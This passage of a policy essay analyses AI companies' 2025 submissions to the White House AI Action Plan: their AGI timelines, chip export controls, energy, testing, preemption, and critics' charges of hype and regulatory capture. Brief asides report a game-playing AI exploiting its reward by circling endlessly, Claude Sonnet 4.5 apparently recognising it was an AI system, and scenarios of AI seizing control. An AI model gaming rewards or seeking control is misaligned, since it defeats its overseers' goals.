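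IBM relied on older evidence to argue that open models were safe. It cited a 2024 RAND report as finding that leading models gave would-be bioweapons makers nothing they could not get from a web search. Four days before IBM filed, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did give people some help in the company's bioweapons trials. The RAND finding may have been right about the models of its time, but it was weak evidence about the models the action plan would have to cover, a problem a company can easily miss if it leaves out the future of AI.

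IBM and Anthropic also disagreed over the Diffusion Rule's licence exception for small orders. Anthropic wanted the government to lower the exception's limit. IBM wanted the exception to be easier to use, and asked the government to confirm that it covered sales through distributors when the exporter knew the chips' final recipient. IBM accepted export controls on hardware but opposed them on model weights and software.

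Writing for IBM, Montgomery asked Congress to override state AI laws and not to require outside audits. IBM also asked for American diplomats to defend fair use abroad. It made no request on energy, perhaps because it builds far fewer giant data centres than Google or Microsoft. It wrote that companies should compete on how well they "tailor and deploy" AI, services that make up much of what IBM sells.

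### Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI

Microsoft asked for faster permits for data centres and power projects, a stronger grid, worker training and access to government data, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*. Microsoft also supported NIST and stronger protection against AI fraud. PYMNTS reported that the company told the government it was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025, so it already needs the electricity regardless of what AI can do in 2027.

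Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had taken the same approach in January, when he compared AI to the invention of electricity in advice to the incoming administration (Fox Business' *Microsoft offers incoming Trump administration suggestions on AI policy*). In May he testified at the Senate hearing for which Altman wrote that OpenAI would reach AGI during Trump's term. Smith argued in his written testimony that 50-year-old infrastructure could not meet electricity demand from AI, new factories and electrification, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025). Altman also wanted more infrastructure, but Smith based his case partly on needs unrelated to AI.

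Amazon wanted simpler rules for nuclear power and transmission, international standards for AI, and practical training for workers, PYMNTS reported. It also urged agencies to move from their own data centres to cloud services, which Amazon sells.

Neither Axios nor PYMNTS mentions a letter from Nvidia or from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but both companies may have filed one, because the two articles cover only a handful of the responses that NITRD published. Nvidia made its position public in a January statement that called the Diffusion Rule misguided and credited the first Trump administration with letting American companies win without compromising national security. The statement described AI as already "an integral part of every new application". This description is useful to a chip seller because it makes export limits look like limits on ordinary computing.

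### Which requests came with a timeline claim

The table compares the seven companies whose letters are known at least in part. "Not reported" means press accounts of a letter mention no position. Microsoft's view of the Diffusion Rule comes from its separate public criticism in February.

| Company | Timing claim | Use of DeepSeek | Chip exports | Energy | Testing | Preemption | Fair use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
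| Anthropic | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | R1 answered bioweapons questions | Tighter, including the H20 | 50 more gigawatts by 2027 | By government; required by law if evidence of critical risks appears | No request | No request |
| OpenAI | "Approaches" AGI; no date | America's lead is narrow | Keep controls on China; open more countries | Public finance, faster permits, new lines | Voluntary, in return for relief from state laws | Yes | Yes |
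| Google | "Progress toward" AGI; no date | None | Lighter burden on cloud companies | Faster permits, new lines | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Not reported | It will set the standard if America restricts open models | Not reported; no controls on open models | Not reported | Not reported | Criticised differing state rules | Yes, by executive order |
| Microsoft | Not reported | Not reported | Looser Diffusion Rule | Faster permits, stronger grid | Support for NIST | Not reported | Not reported; wanted government data |
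| Amazon | Not reported | Not reported | Wanted access to chips | Simpler rules for nuclear power and transmission | International standards | Not reported | Not reported |
| IBM | None | None | Hardware controls only; easier small orders | No request | Voluntary; no required audits | Yes | Yes |

Companies made energy requests whether they gave a date, made a vague claim or had no reported claim. OpenAI and Google asked for both federal preemption of state laws and fair use after mentioning AGI without a date, and IBM asked for both without a timing claim. Anthropic, the only company to give a date, asked for neither, which is the opposite of what one might expect if companies made forecasts mainly to win lighter rules. PYMNTS reported that Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which don't train frontier models, also wanted federal law to override state law.

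Anthropic also made two requests that no other company did: broadly tighter limits on chip sales, and a legal requirement for testing if the evidence justified it. Both would restrict AI companies or their suppliers. Because only one letter gave a date, the table cannot separate the effect of the forecast from that of Anthropic's other differences, such as its long-standing concern with safety and its not selling chips.

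IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) found similar requests from companies in a much larger sample. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations' responses. About 24% of the recommendations concerned infrastructure and only 4% concerned export controls. Frontier developers tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and America's role abroad, and to avoid discussing evidence of risks. Anthropic was an exception and put testing first.

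### Why a company might leave the date out

Companies could justify most of these requests without predicting when AGI would arrive. In 2025, data centres were already short of power, copyright owners were suing over training data, and state legislators had introduced hundreds of bills. Agencies could save money with software already on sale. An official who thought AGI was 30 years away could accept all of these arguments, but would not be persuaded by a letter that relied on AGI arriving within a few years. If the predicted date passed without AGI, the company's other arguments would also become less credible.

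Microsoft and Nvidia were still making a version of this case in 2026. In a letter published in August, Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership will be judged "not by one frontier AI model" but by how widely AI spreads through the economy. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* is nearly identical. On that view, when a laboratory first builds AGI matters less than how many businesses and agencies use the AI that already exists.

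A forecast can also lead to the rules that a company hopes to avoid. If officials believe that AI will match Nobel laureates in two years, they have good reason to test it, restrict it or make its developers liable for harm. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", and predicting such powerful AI would have undercut that complaint.

But officials find it harder to plan when companies don't give a date. A power plant takes years to build, and the right size for it depends on how much AI people will be using when it opens, which is why Google included a forecast of electricity demand. Tests for dangerous AI abilities also take time to develop. Google asked for such tests because of "progress toward" AGI but didn't indicate how long officials had to prepare.

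Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was giving dates in public at the time. In January 2025 he said on the Big Technology podcast that AGI was probably three to five years away (2028 to 2030). On 17 March, four days after Google filed its letter, he told reporters in London that it would start to emerge over the next five to ten years (2030 to 2035), according to CNBC. He was describing a system with all the complicated abilities that people have, a stricter definition than Altman's.

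The two ranges overlap only at 2030, so to give a date Google would have had to choose between them or explain the difference. The March range also begins more than a year after Trump leaves office. Anthropic could tell the administration that powerful AI would arrive before then, but Google could not say that about AGI if it used Hassabis's March estimate. Google may therefore have left out a date because the forecast was too distant to help, as well as because it was cautious about regulation or, as a large and varied company, did not want to commit itself to one executive's view. Hassabis had shared his estimate openly, but officials who relied on Google's letter would not have known about it.

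## The critics' case that the forecasts serve the companies

Anthropic told the White House when it expected powerful AI to arrive but did not ask for preemption or fair use, so it was not using its forecast to seek lighter rules. Critics, several of whom also have money at stake, have argued that such forecasts help companies in other ways, by attracting capital, making competitors' products look dangerous, or making whatever a company already wanted seem more urgent.

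### Three accusations

People who call the forecasts self-serving may mean that executives don't believe them, that executives are unconsciously biased, or that executives believe them but use them selectively. Each accusation needs different evidence.

To show that an executive who predicts powerful AI within a few years doesn't believe it, a critic would need evidence of what the executive thinks in private. Emails or investor documents that gave a much later date would be strong evidence. Long-term plans that make sense only if AGI is far off would be weaker evidence, since a company might make them in case its forecast is wrong.

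A biased executive believes their own forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, but would have given a later date if they had no stake in the answer. Private emails would not reveal this bias, because they would match the executive's public statements. To detect it, a critic would have to compare forecasters who have similar knowledge but different stakes, or check whether the errors in a long series of forecasts mostly favor the companies.

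Comparisons between company and outside forecasts are hard to interpret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, 20 years later than Anthropic's date for powerful AI. The gap could exist because a stake in AI makes people too optimistic. It could also exist because company staff see models before outsiders do, and because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company. Outside estimates have since moved much closer to the companies' dates, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

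An executive can sincerely hold a belief and still use it selectively, by mentioning it only where it helps or drawing only the convenient conclusions from it. Most of the evidence is public, so critics can compare what a company tells different audiences and check whether its requests match its stated beliefs. For example, Anthropic said almost nothing about loss of control in its March 2025 letter, three weeks after it had raised the subject in Paris. This accusation is the easiest to prove, but also the least damaging, because most people who lobby governments do the same.

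Showing that a forecast was profitable establishes a motive, but the motive is the same for all three accusations.

### Forecasts that attract money

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which surrounds a particular product and fades if the product disappoints, from "deep hype". Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which makes them "nearly impossible to verify in the present".

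The theory describes a cycle. AGI is vague enough for investors and officials to read their own hopes into it. Executives say it is close, which creates urgency, but they set no firm deadline that could disappoint anyone. Investors then pay for data centres, which make AGI look inevitable and the next promise more believable. Warnings of catastrophe sustain the cycle as much as promises do, because both present AI as enormously powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves points to the $40 billion that OpenAI set out to raise in April 2025, the largest private funding round for any technology start-up, when there was no agreed definition of AGI.

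The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar case about public support. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use the promise of a technology that might solve everything to justify almost any expense or harm. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concern about data centres' harm to the climate because, he said, AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on ambitious AI research, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed to meet its goals.

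This analysis fits OpenAI's letter well, because Lehane told officials that the industry was approaching AGI but didn't define AGI or give a date. It fits Anthropic's letter much less well, because Anthropic described what powerful AI would be able to do and gave a date of late 2026 or 2027, soon enough for readers to check the forecast.

Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that changes in AGI timelines "often reflect funding cycles" and competitive pressure. That would be good evidence of bias or insincerity, but the paper lists forecasts by different people without comparing them with the dates of funding rounds. One of its examples counts against the claim. In 2011, long before the present investment boom, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

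Both critiques also relied on doubts that AGI was feasible. The AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those doubts have become harder to defend. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues had written that AI coding agents had a crucial role in developing AI, and that a few experts thought AGI had already arrived. The critics can still say that forecasts attract capital whether or not they are true, but for the same reason, the money alone does not show that anyone exaggerated.

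In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) offered the frontier labs' spending as evidence that they believe their forecasts. He wrote that they were "putting our money down on this prediction", with tens of billions of dollars spent on training infrastructure that year and hundreds of billions to come the next. The spending shows that the companies expect AI to be very valuable, since people rarely spend that much on something they expect to fail. But the companies could expect that without believing AI will match Nobel laureates by 2027, and much of the money comes from investors who have heard the forecasts.

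Critics can also doubt AI's economic effects while accepting that the companies are sincere and that progress is fast. Rendall and colleagues report that some sceptics see a limit to how much AI can speed up the economy, because even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production and then become part of how people work.

If the sceptics are right, Anthropic could be correct about when powerful AI will exist and still lead officials to expect its effects too soon. The sceptics' argument is strongest for the economy, where a hospital or tax office has to change how it works before it gains much from a better model. It is weaker for some of the dangers, because a person who wants to build a biological weapon doesn't have to wait for institutions to adapt, and AI companies can start using their own tools very quickly.

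### Who tells the story of a race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues that the United States is largely racing against an opponent it has invented. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

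The article then discusses who gains from the story. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, the chief executive of Scale AI, a military contractor, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". In 2017 Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's March 2025 letter, including at least one in every proposal. A researcher at the think tank New America told the site that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

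The 2017 story is the closest any of these critics come to evidence of insincerity, but it reports an official's impression and does not show what Altman believed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the safer claim that the letters from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show how thoroughly the industry has adopted the language of national security. Even Google, which gave no date for AGI, wrote of a "global AI competition".

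Transformer concedes that some people who tell the story are "true believers", and that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. It quotes an adviser in Beijing who says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the adviser is right, the export controls may be part of the reason China is not racing, and Amodei could count that as a success. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links to Anthropic and supported think tanks that influenced the Biden administration's chip controls. The article is more credible because it criticises a policy that its main funder helped to shape.

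Some critics accept most of the companies' assumptions and still reject the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, first present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The first two rows of the table give one country's payoff in their version of the game. The third row illustrates their objection by subtracting 1.5 points for the extra danger of war, misuse or loss of control.

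| What the country does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 2 |
| Races, with the added danger counted | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the original game, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Once it counts the danger, it does better by holding back if its rival holds back (3 against 2.5) and by racing if its rival races (0.5 against 0), so its best choice depends on what it believes about the rival. An American government that wrongly believes China is racing would therefore start to race, which would give China a reason to do the same. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story a "dangerous fiction" partly because acting on it could make it true.

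He accepts part of Amodei's argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he agrees that AI may at some point allow whoever leads to keep the lead indefinitely.

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

On 13 October 2025 Clark published the text of a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was deeply afraid. His evidence included signs that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI system.

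David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied the next day by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The charge follows an argument familiar from other industries. A rich company can afford the lawyers and tests that a new law requires, while a small competitor may not be able to, so the law can help the rich company even though it costs both of them money. Voters and legislators are more likely to support such a law if they are frightened. Clark said something similar in the speech: "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He was urging AI companies to listen to the public before a crisis came.

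Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Amodei replied more fully in a statement that month. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, requires only the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and its revenue was running at about $7 billion a year. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". Anthropic was also giving up revenue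 by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, which he said no other frontier lab did.

The exemption answers the claim about start-ups well, at least for SB 53. The point about customers is weaker, because it applies to start-ups that build on Claude but not to those that train their own models and compete with Anthropic. The exemption also does not rule out an advantage over large competitors, since a law based on Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic less to follow than it would cost a company starting from nothing. Amodei also listed areas of agreement with the administration, including a $200 million defence contract. That may have helped to calm the dispute, but a company can agree with officials and still seek favourable rules.

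Sacks overstated Anthropic's influence on the states. Legislators had introduced nearly 800 AI bills by March 2025, and Anthropic publicly supported very few. Sacks also had a financial interest of his own, since Transformer describes him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, which all develop AI.

"Fear-mongering" suggests that the fear was false or at least inflated. The best evidence that Clark and Amodei did not invent it is that they had the same worry years before they founded Anthropic. In December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system never finished the race, because it could score more by driving the boat in circles and repeatedly setting it on fire. Amodei said at the time that the boat "explains the safety problem". This history does not rule out later exaggeration, and it is little help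 in explaining how they chose which laws to support.

The charge became harder to answer in 2026, when Amodei asked for much stronger rules. In July he had to deny wanting a ban on open models. Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying that protecting AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". According to Capital Brief, he wanted the government to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed". He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a more capable one. A month earlier, Anthropic had told the Senate that Alibaba had distilled its models on a record scale. A crackdown might slow Chinese AI, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations, so it is unclear from the request alone which aim mattered more.

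### Jensen Huang's objections

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has disputed Amodei's claims since at least June 2025. Asked in Paris about Amodei's prediction that AI could replace half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Fortune (2025), Huang thought Amodei believed AI was "so scary that only they should do it" and so expensive that nobody else should.

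Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei called the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said his father's death in 2006, from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years, had taught him how urgent medical progress was. The story is a good answer to people who think he dislikes technology, but it is not direct evidence about whether he wants to limit competition. In March 2025 he asked for legally required tests if the evidence justified them, which is more relevant because the tests would have applied to Anthropic too.

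Huang's accusation became more explicit in 2026. In July he told Axios (2026) that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage", and urged officials to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported in September that Huang saw "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. The title is his explanation of why other AI leaders warn of one. He inferred their motives because he thought no reasonable person could believe the warnings. That inference is weak, because many academics with no AI company to protect also take the danger seriously.

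Nvidia has a lot to lose if officials believe Amodei. A slowdown could reduce demand for its chips, and tighter export controls would close off the Chinese market. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) notes that the administration had allowed Nvidia to resume some exports to China and was investigating whether others had broken the rules. Having an interest in the outcome does not make either Huang or Amodei wrong. Huang's interest gives him a reason to reject the AI companies' warnings but not their high expectations for AI, because Nvidia is a major supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which buy more chips the more they expect from AI.

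Huang has shown little objection to rapid progress. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Huang advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that Huang also led a push at the White House to rename AI "super intelligence".

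### DeepSeek as a reason for old requests

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, read the companies' letters in March 2025 and accused OpenAI and Meta of using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought "before anyone had heard of" it. Both companies had indeed made similar arguments in 2024. Newton thought it "absurd" to suggest that America would lose to China at once if AI companies had to pay for training data. Platformer added that Anthropic, too, "leans on the specter of DeepSeek". Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic and that he co-hosts a podcast at the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI.

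A company that repeats an old request is not necessarily being dishonest. If it has warned for a year about Chinese competition, it can fairly point to a strong Chinese model when one appears. But if the company would have drawn the same conclusion had DeepSeek's R1 failed, R1's success only illustrates its argument and isn't evidence for it. Meta could have cited a weak R1 as proof that American openness was winning. Amodei took R1's success as a reason for tighter chip controls, but he could have taken its failure as proof that the controls worked.

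Anthropic's use of R1 in its letter was partly different, because the company's own bioweapons tests of the model were new evidence for the government testing it requested. But Sacks did roughly what Newton accused the companies of doing when he said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. Trump had revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released the model.

### Warnings larger than the requests

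People worried about AI safety make almost the opposite complaint to Sacks's. They ask why a company that really expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within one presidential term requested so little. Mowshowitz had made a milder version of this complaint about Anthropic's letter, and Platformer found that OpenAI's and Google's letters each used the word "safety" only once.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list of possible catastrophes gives a rough measure of the gap:

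- AI systems with the wrong goals take control.
- A small group uses AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- Repeated disruptions add up until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems that are each doing what they were told.

Anthropic's chip controls were meant to prevent a version of the second, domination by a hostile state. Its letter proposed one study relevant to the first and nothing aimed at the other three. Trying to keep rivals from building powerful AI might even have increased the danger of the third.

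Clark's speech in October 2025 had a similar mismatch between its warning and its requests. After describing AI as a mysterious creature that he feared, he asked the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor harm to children, and publish details about systems that might not do what people want, but he did not ask for a power to stop any of them. He explained that AI companies should spend less time promoting their own views of the danger and more time listening, because the rest of the world deserved a vote. Anthropic's requests had also been restrained that July, when it welcomed the administration's action plan and named export controls and transparency standards as the crucial next steps.

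Amodei later explained that nothing stronger had seemed possible. That amounts to admitting that he used a sincere belief selectively, because officials in 2025 heard the forecast but not how much regulation he thought it might justify. But his restraint counts against Sacks's account, because a company that was inventing dangers to win burdensome rules would probably have asked for more of them in March 2025.

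OpenAI's requests are harder to explain this way. A company that expected AGI soon and took its dangers seriously might have accepted weak rules because it could get nothing better, but OpenAI asked the government to remove some of the rules states had begun to propose.

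## Whether the requests depend on the dates

The critics disagree about why companies predict powerful AI, but most of them assume that the predictions made the companies' requests more persuasive. One way to check is to ask whether an official in March 2025 should have answered a request differently if they had known that powerful AI would arrive in 2027, in 2035, or never. If not, the forecast added nothing to the request. By this test, the forecast matters a great deal for limits on chip sales and hardly at all for preemption or fair use.

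### Why a near date favours chip controls

Amodei wanted to keep millions of chips out of China because he expected AI smarter than almost everyone in 2026 or 2027. If he was right, the important number is how many good chips each country has running by then. A Chinese company that needed more chips in 2025 could try to buy them, but a new Chinese factory would open too late to help. The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and took about five years to start production there. At that pace, a Chinese plant begun in response to the 2025 controls would start production around 2030.

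If powerful AI arrives in 2035, the chips China bought in 2025 will hardly matter. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a cluster just large enough for a frontier run in 2025 would supply about an eighteenth of the computing power needed for one in 2027 (4.2² ≈ 18), and by 2035 its owner would probably have scrapped it. China's position would depend on the chip factories it had built by then, and an American export ban helps Chinese chipmakers pay for those factories by leaving the Chinese market to them.

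People on both sides of the debate accept this reasoning. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, contrasts Amodei with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and doubts that the controls will work if transformative AI takes a decade or longer. ICLE adds that one danger grows with time, because China might be more willing to attack Taiwan once it no longer needs Taiwanese chips but the United States still does.

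Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman also tied the policy to the pace of AI. They wanted controls tightened "to the limits of enforceability", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026). Brookings agreed that the answer depended on how near superintelligence was, but it favoured looser controls because it thought AI scaling had hit a wall. AI has since advanced too quickly for that premise to hold, so the case for strict controls is now stronger by Brookings' own reasoning.

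### How long China needs to catch up

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million. McGuire had also estimated 4% for 2026, on the generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips, and expected the figure to fall to 2% in 2027.

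Epoch AI attributes the shortage mainly to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

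Other figures suggest faster progress in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Forkast cites a Bernstein Research projection that China's production capacity will exceed its demand by 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* describes China's lag in memory as "one cycle, not one decade".

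Bernstein and Epoch AI could both be right, because they make different comparisons. Chinese factories could supply everything that Chinese customers order and still produce a small fraction of America's computing power. Bernstein's comparison matters more to Nvidia's shareholders, while Epoch AI's matters more to anyone worried about which country will have more AI. But for now, Huawei can't fill even the orders it has. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company moved the training version of its next chip forward by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up.

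The estimates become much less certain after 2030. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese chipmakers lack them. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), citing Reuters, said China was testing a prototype and wanted working chips from it by 2028, though 2030 was more realistic. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which would partly make up for the missing machines. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's 2030 output is equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but under a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

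Amodei's argument therefore did not depend on powerful AI arriving as early as 2027. If the controls can preserve most of the American lead until at least 2030, a forecast of 2030 would have supported them about as well. A forecast of 2035 would have supported them much less. In a reply to the post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, someone who works on chip export policy thought China could largely catch up after 2035 but was much less likely to do so before then.

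How much a request depends on the dates also varies with the type of control. A limit on finished chips affects AI within a year or two, roughly the time a company needs to install new chips and train a model on them. A limit on chip-making machines takes longer to have an effect but lasts longer, and it still holds back Chinese factories. Anthropic (2025) mentioned chip-making tools, but three of its four specific requests concerned sales of finished chips, where a near date most strengthens the case for limits. The fourth was for enforcement money.

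If powerful AI never arrives, the controls mostly cost American companies sales, though they may also slow Chinese military uses of ordinary AI. The Institute for Progress (2025) asked for a ban on the H20 in its comment letter without giving a date for powerful AI, but it warned that broad bans could push global supply chains away from American technology. For countries where smuggling was common, it proposed a lower cap on unlicensed orders, with extra chips allowed if they had features such as location tracking. A rule like that depends less on the forecast, because it hinders smugglers while giving up fewer legitimate sales. The Cato Institute, which also gave no date, opposed the Diffusion Rule altogether, arguing that developers need worldwide revenue and usage data to stay ahead.

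### Fifty gigawatts in 22 to 34 months

In its March 2025 letter, Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts "by 2027", which left 22 months if that meant the start of the year and 34 if it meant the end. The country would have had to add between 18 and 27 gigawatts a year for AI alone. In 2024 it had added 51 gigawatts for all purposes, much of it solar power, which data centres cannot rely on at night. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a forum post, put the target at only about 4% of the capacity of the American grid.

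Four months after the letter, Anthropic published typical times for the work involved. The last column shows when each step would have finished if it had begun in March 2025.

| Step | Typical time | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Build a gigawatt-scale data centre, once approved | Up to 2 years | By March 2027 |
| Get transformers and circuit breakers from American makers | About 3 years | March 2028 |
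| Connect a new power plant to the grid | 4 to 6 years | March 2029 to March 2031 |
| Complete a new transmission line | More than 10 years on average | After March 2035 |

Only the data centre itself could be ready by the end of 2027, and its builders would have needed permits first. The White House's action plan was not due until late July 2025, 29 months before the end of 2027. Allowing two years for construction leaves about five months for approvals, including any time agencies needed to change their rules. Anthropic said construction permits in China typically take three to six months, so American agencies would have had to issue permits about as quickly, starting almost as soon as the plan appeared.

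Faster permits would not have solved the equipment shortage either. A company could avoid some delays by importing transformers, or by building gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. But a project that already had equipment on order in March 2025 probably had many of its permits too, so reform would have helped it less. The near date made Anthropic's request urgent, but it also left too little time for permitting reform, the request's main remedy, to work.

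With a 2035 date, the same reform looks much better. There would be time to build power plants and connect them, and a shorter approval process might bring even new transmission lines into service before they were needed. In June 2025, OpenAI asked for quicker permits for such lines, according to Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025). OpenAI's October target of 100 gigawatts a year was to start in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid*. Meeting it would have meant nearly doubling the 2024 rate of construction with about two months' notice.

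If powerful AI never arrives, the value of the energy requests depends on who pays. Quicker permits mainly reduce environmental review and local control, and factories and households can use the extra power. Public loans and advance purchases of computing power, which OpenAI wanted, are riskier because taxpayers could be left with data centres nobody needed if demand for AI fell short.

### Testing as insurance

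Anthropic asked for government testing, which would require a team of specialists, secure computers and keeping an existing institute open. The Institute for Progress wanted that institute to report to national security officials on American and foreign models. Neither said how much the testing would cost, though the Institute for Progress noted that the export control bureau wanted an extra $32 million, a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter.

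Suppose testing cost $50 million a year. If officials started in 2025 and powerful AI came in 2035, they would have spent $500 million, some of it earlier than necessary. If they waited and powerful AI came in 2027, they might have no useful tests ready, because a new team has to hire people, get security clearances and work out what to measure. The harm from having no tests could be much greater than the money spent early, so an official who thought there was even a 10% chance of powerful AI by 2027 had good reason to agree.

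Officials also needed tests for dangers that could arrive before powerful AI. Anthropic expected "dramatic capability advancements" within two to four years, particularly in areas related to biological weapons and cybersecurity. A model can be dangerous in either field without matching a Nobel laureate in most disciplines. Even if powerful AI never arrives, the tests would help agencies check foreign models for hidden flaws before using them.

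Compulsory testing is a bigger commitment because it can delay a company's products. Anthropic asked for it only if there was evidence of critical national security risks. The forecast is almost irrelevant to this request, since Congress could wait for the evidence whether it came in 2026 or 2034.

### State laws, copyright and government purchasing

Many of the organisations that wanted a single national policy on AI gave no forecast. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary of the comments, lists the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, among those supporting a national policy. They argued that differing state rules would raise costs and slow innovation, an argument that does not depend on what AI can do in 2027.

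A near date can even weaken the case for preemption. If powerful AI is two years away, Congress may not pass a federal law in time, and overriding state laws would then leave no rules at all. If it is ten years away, Congress has time to write a good law, and without preemption companies would face differing state rules for longer. OpenAI could answer that state rules might slow American companies just when their lead matters most, but in March 2025 few if any states had a law on frontier models that could have caused much delay.

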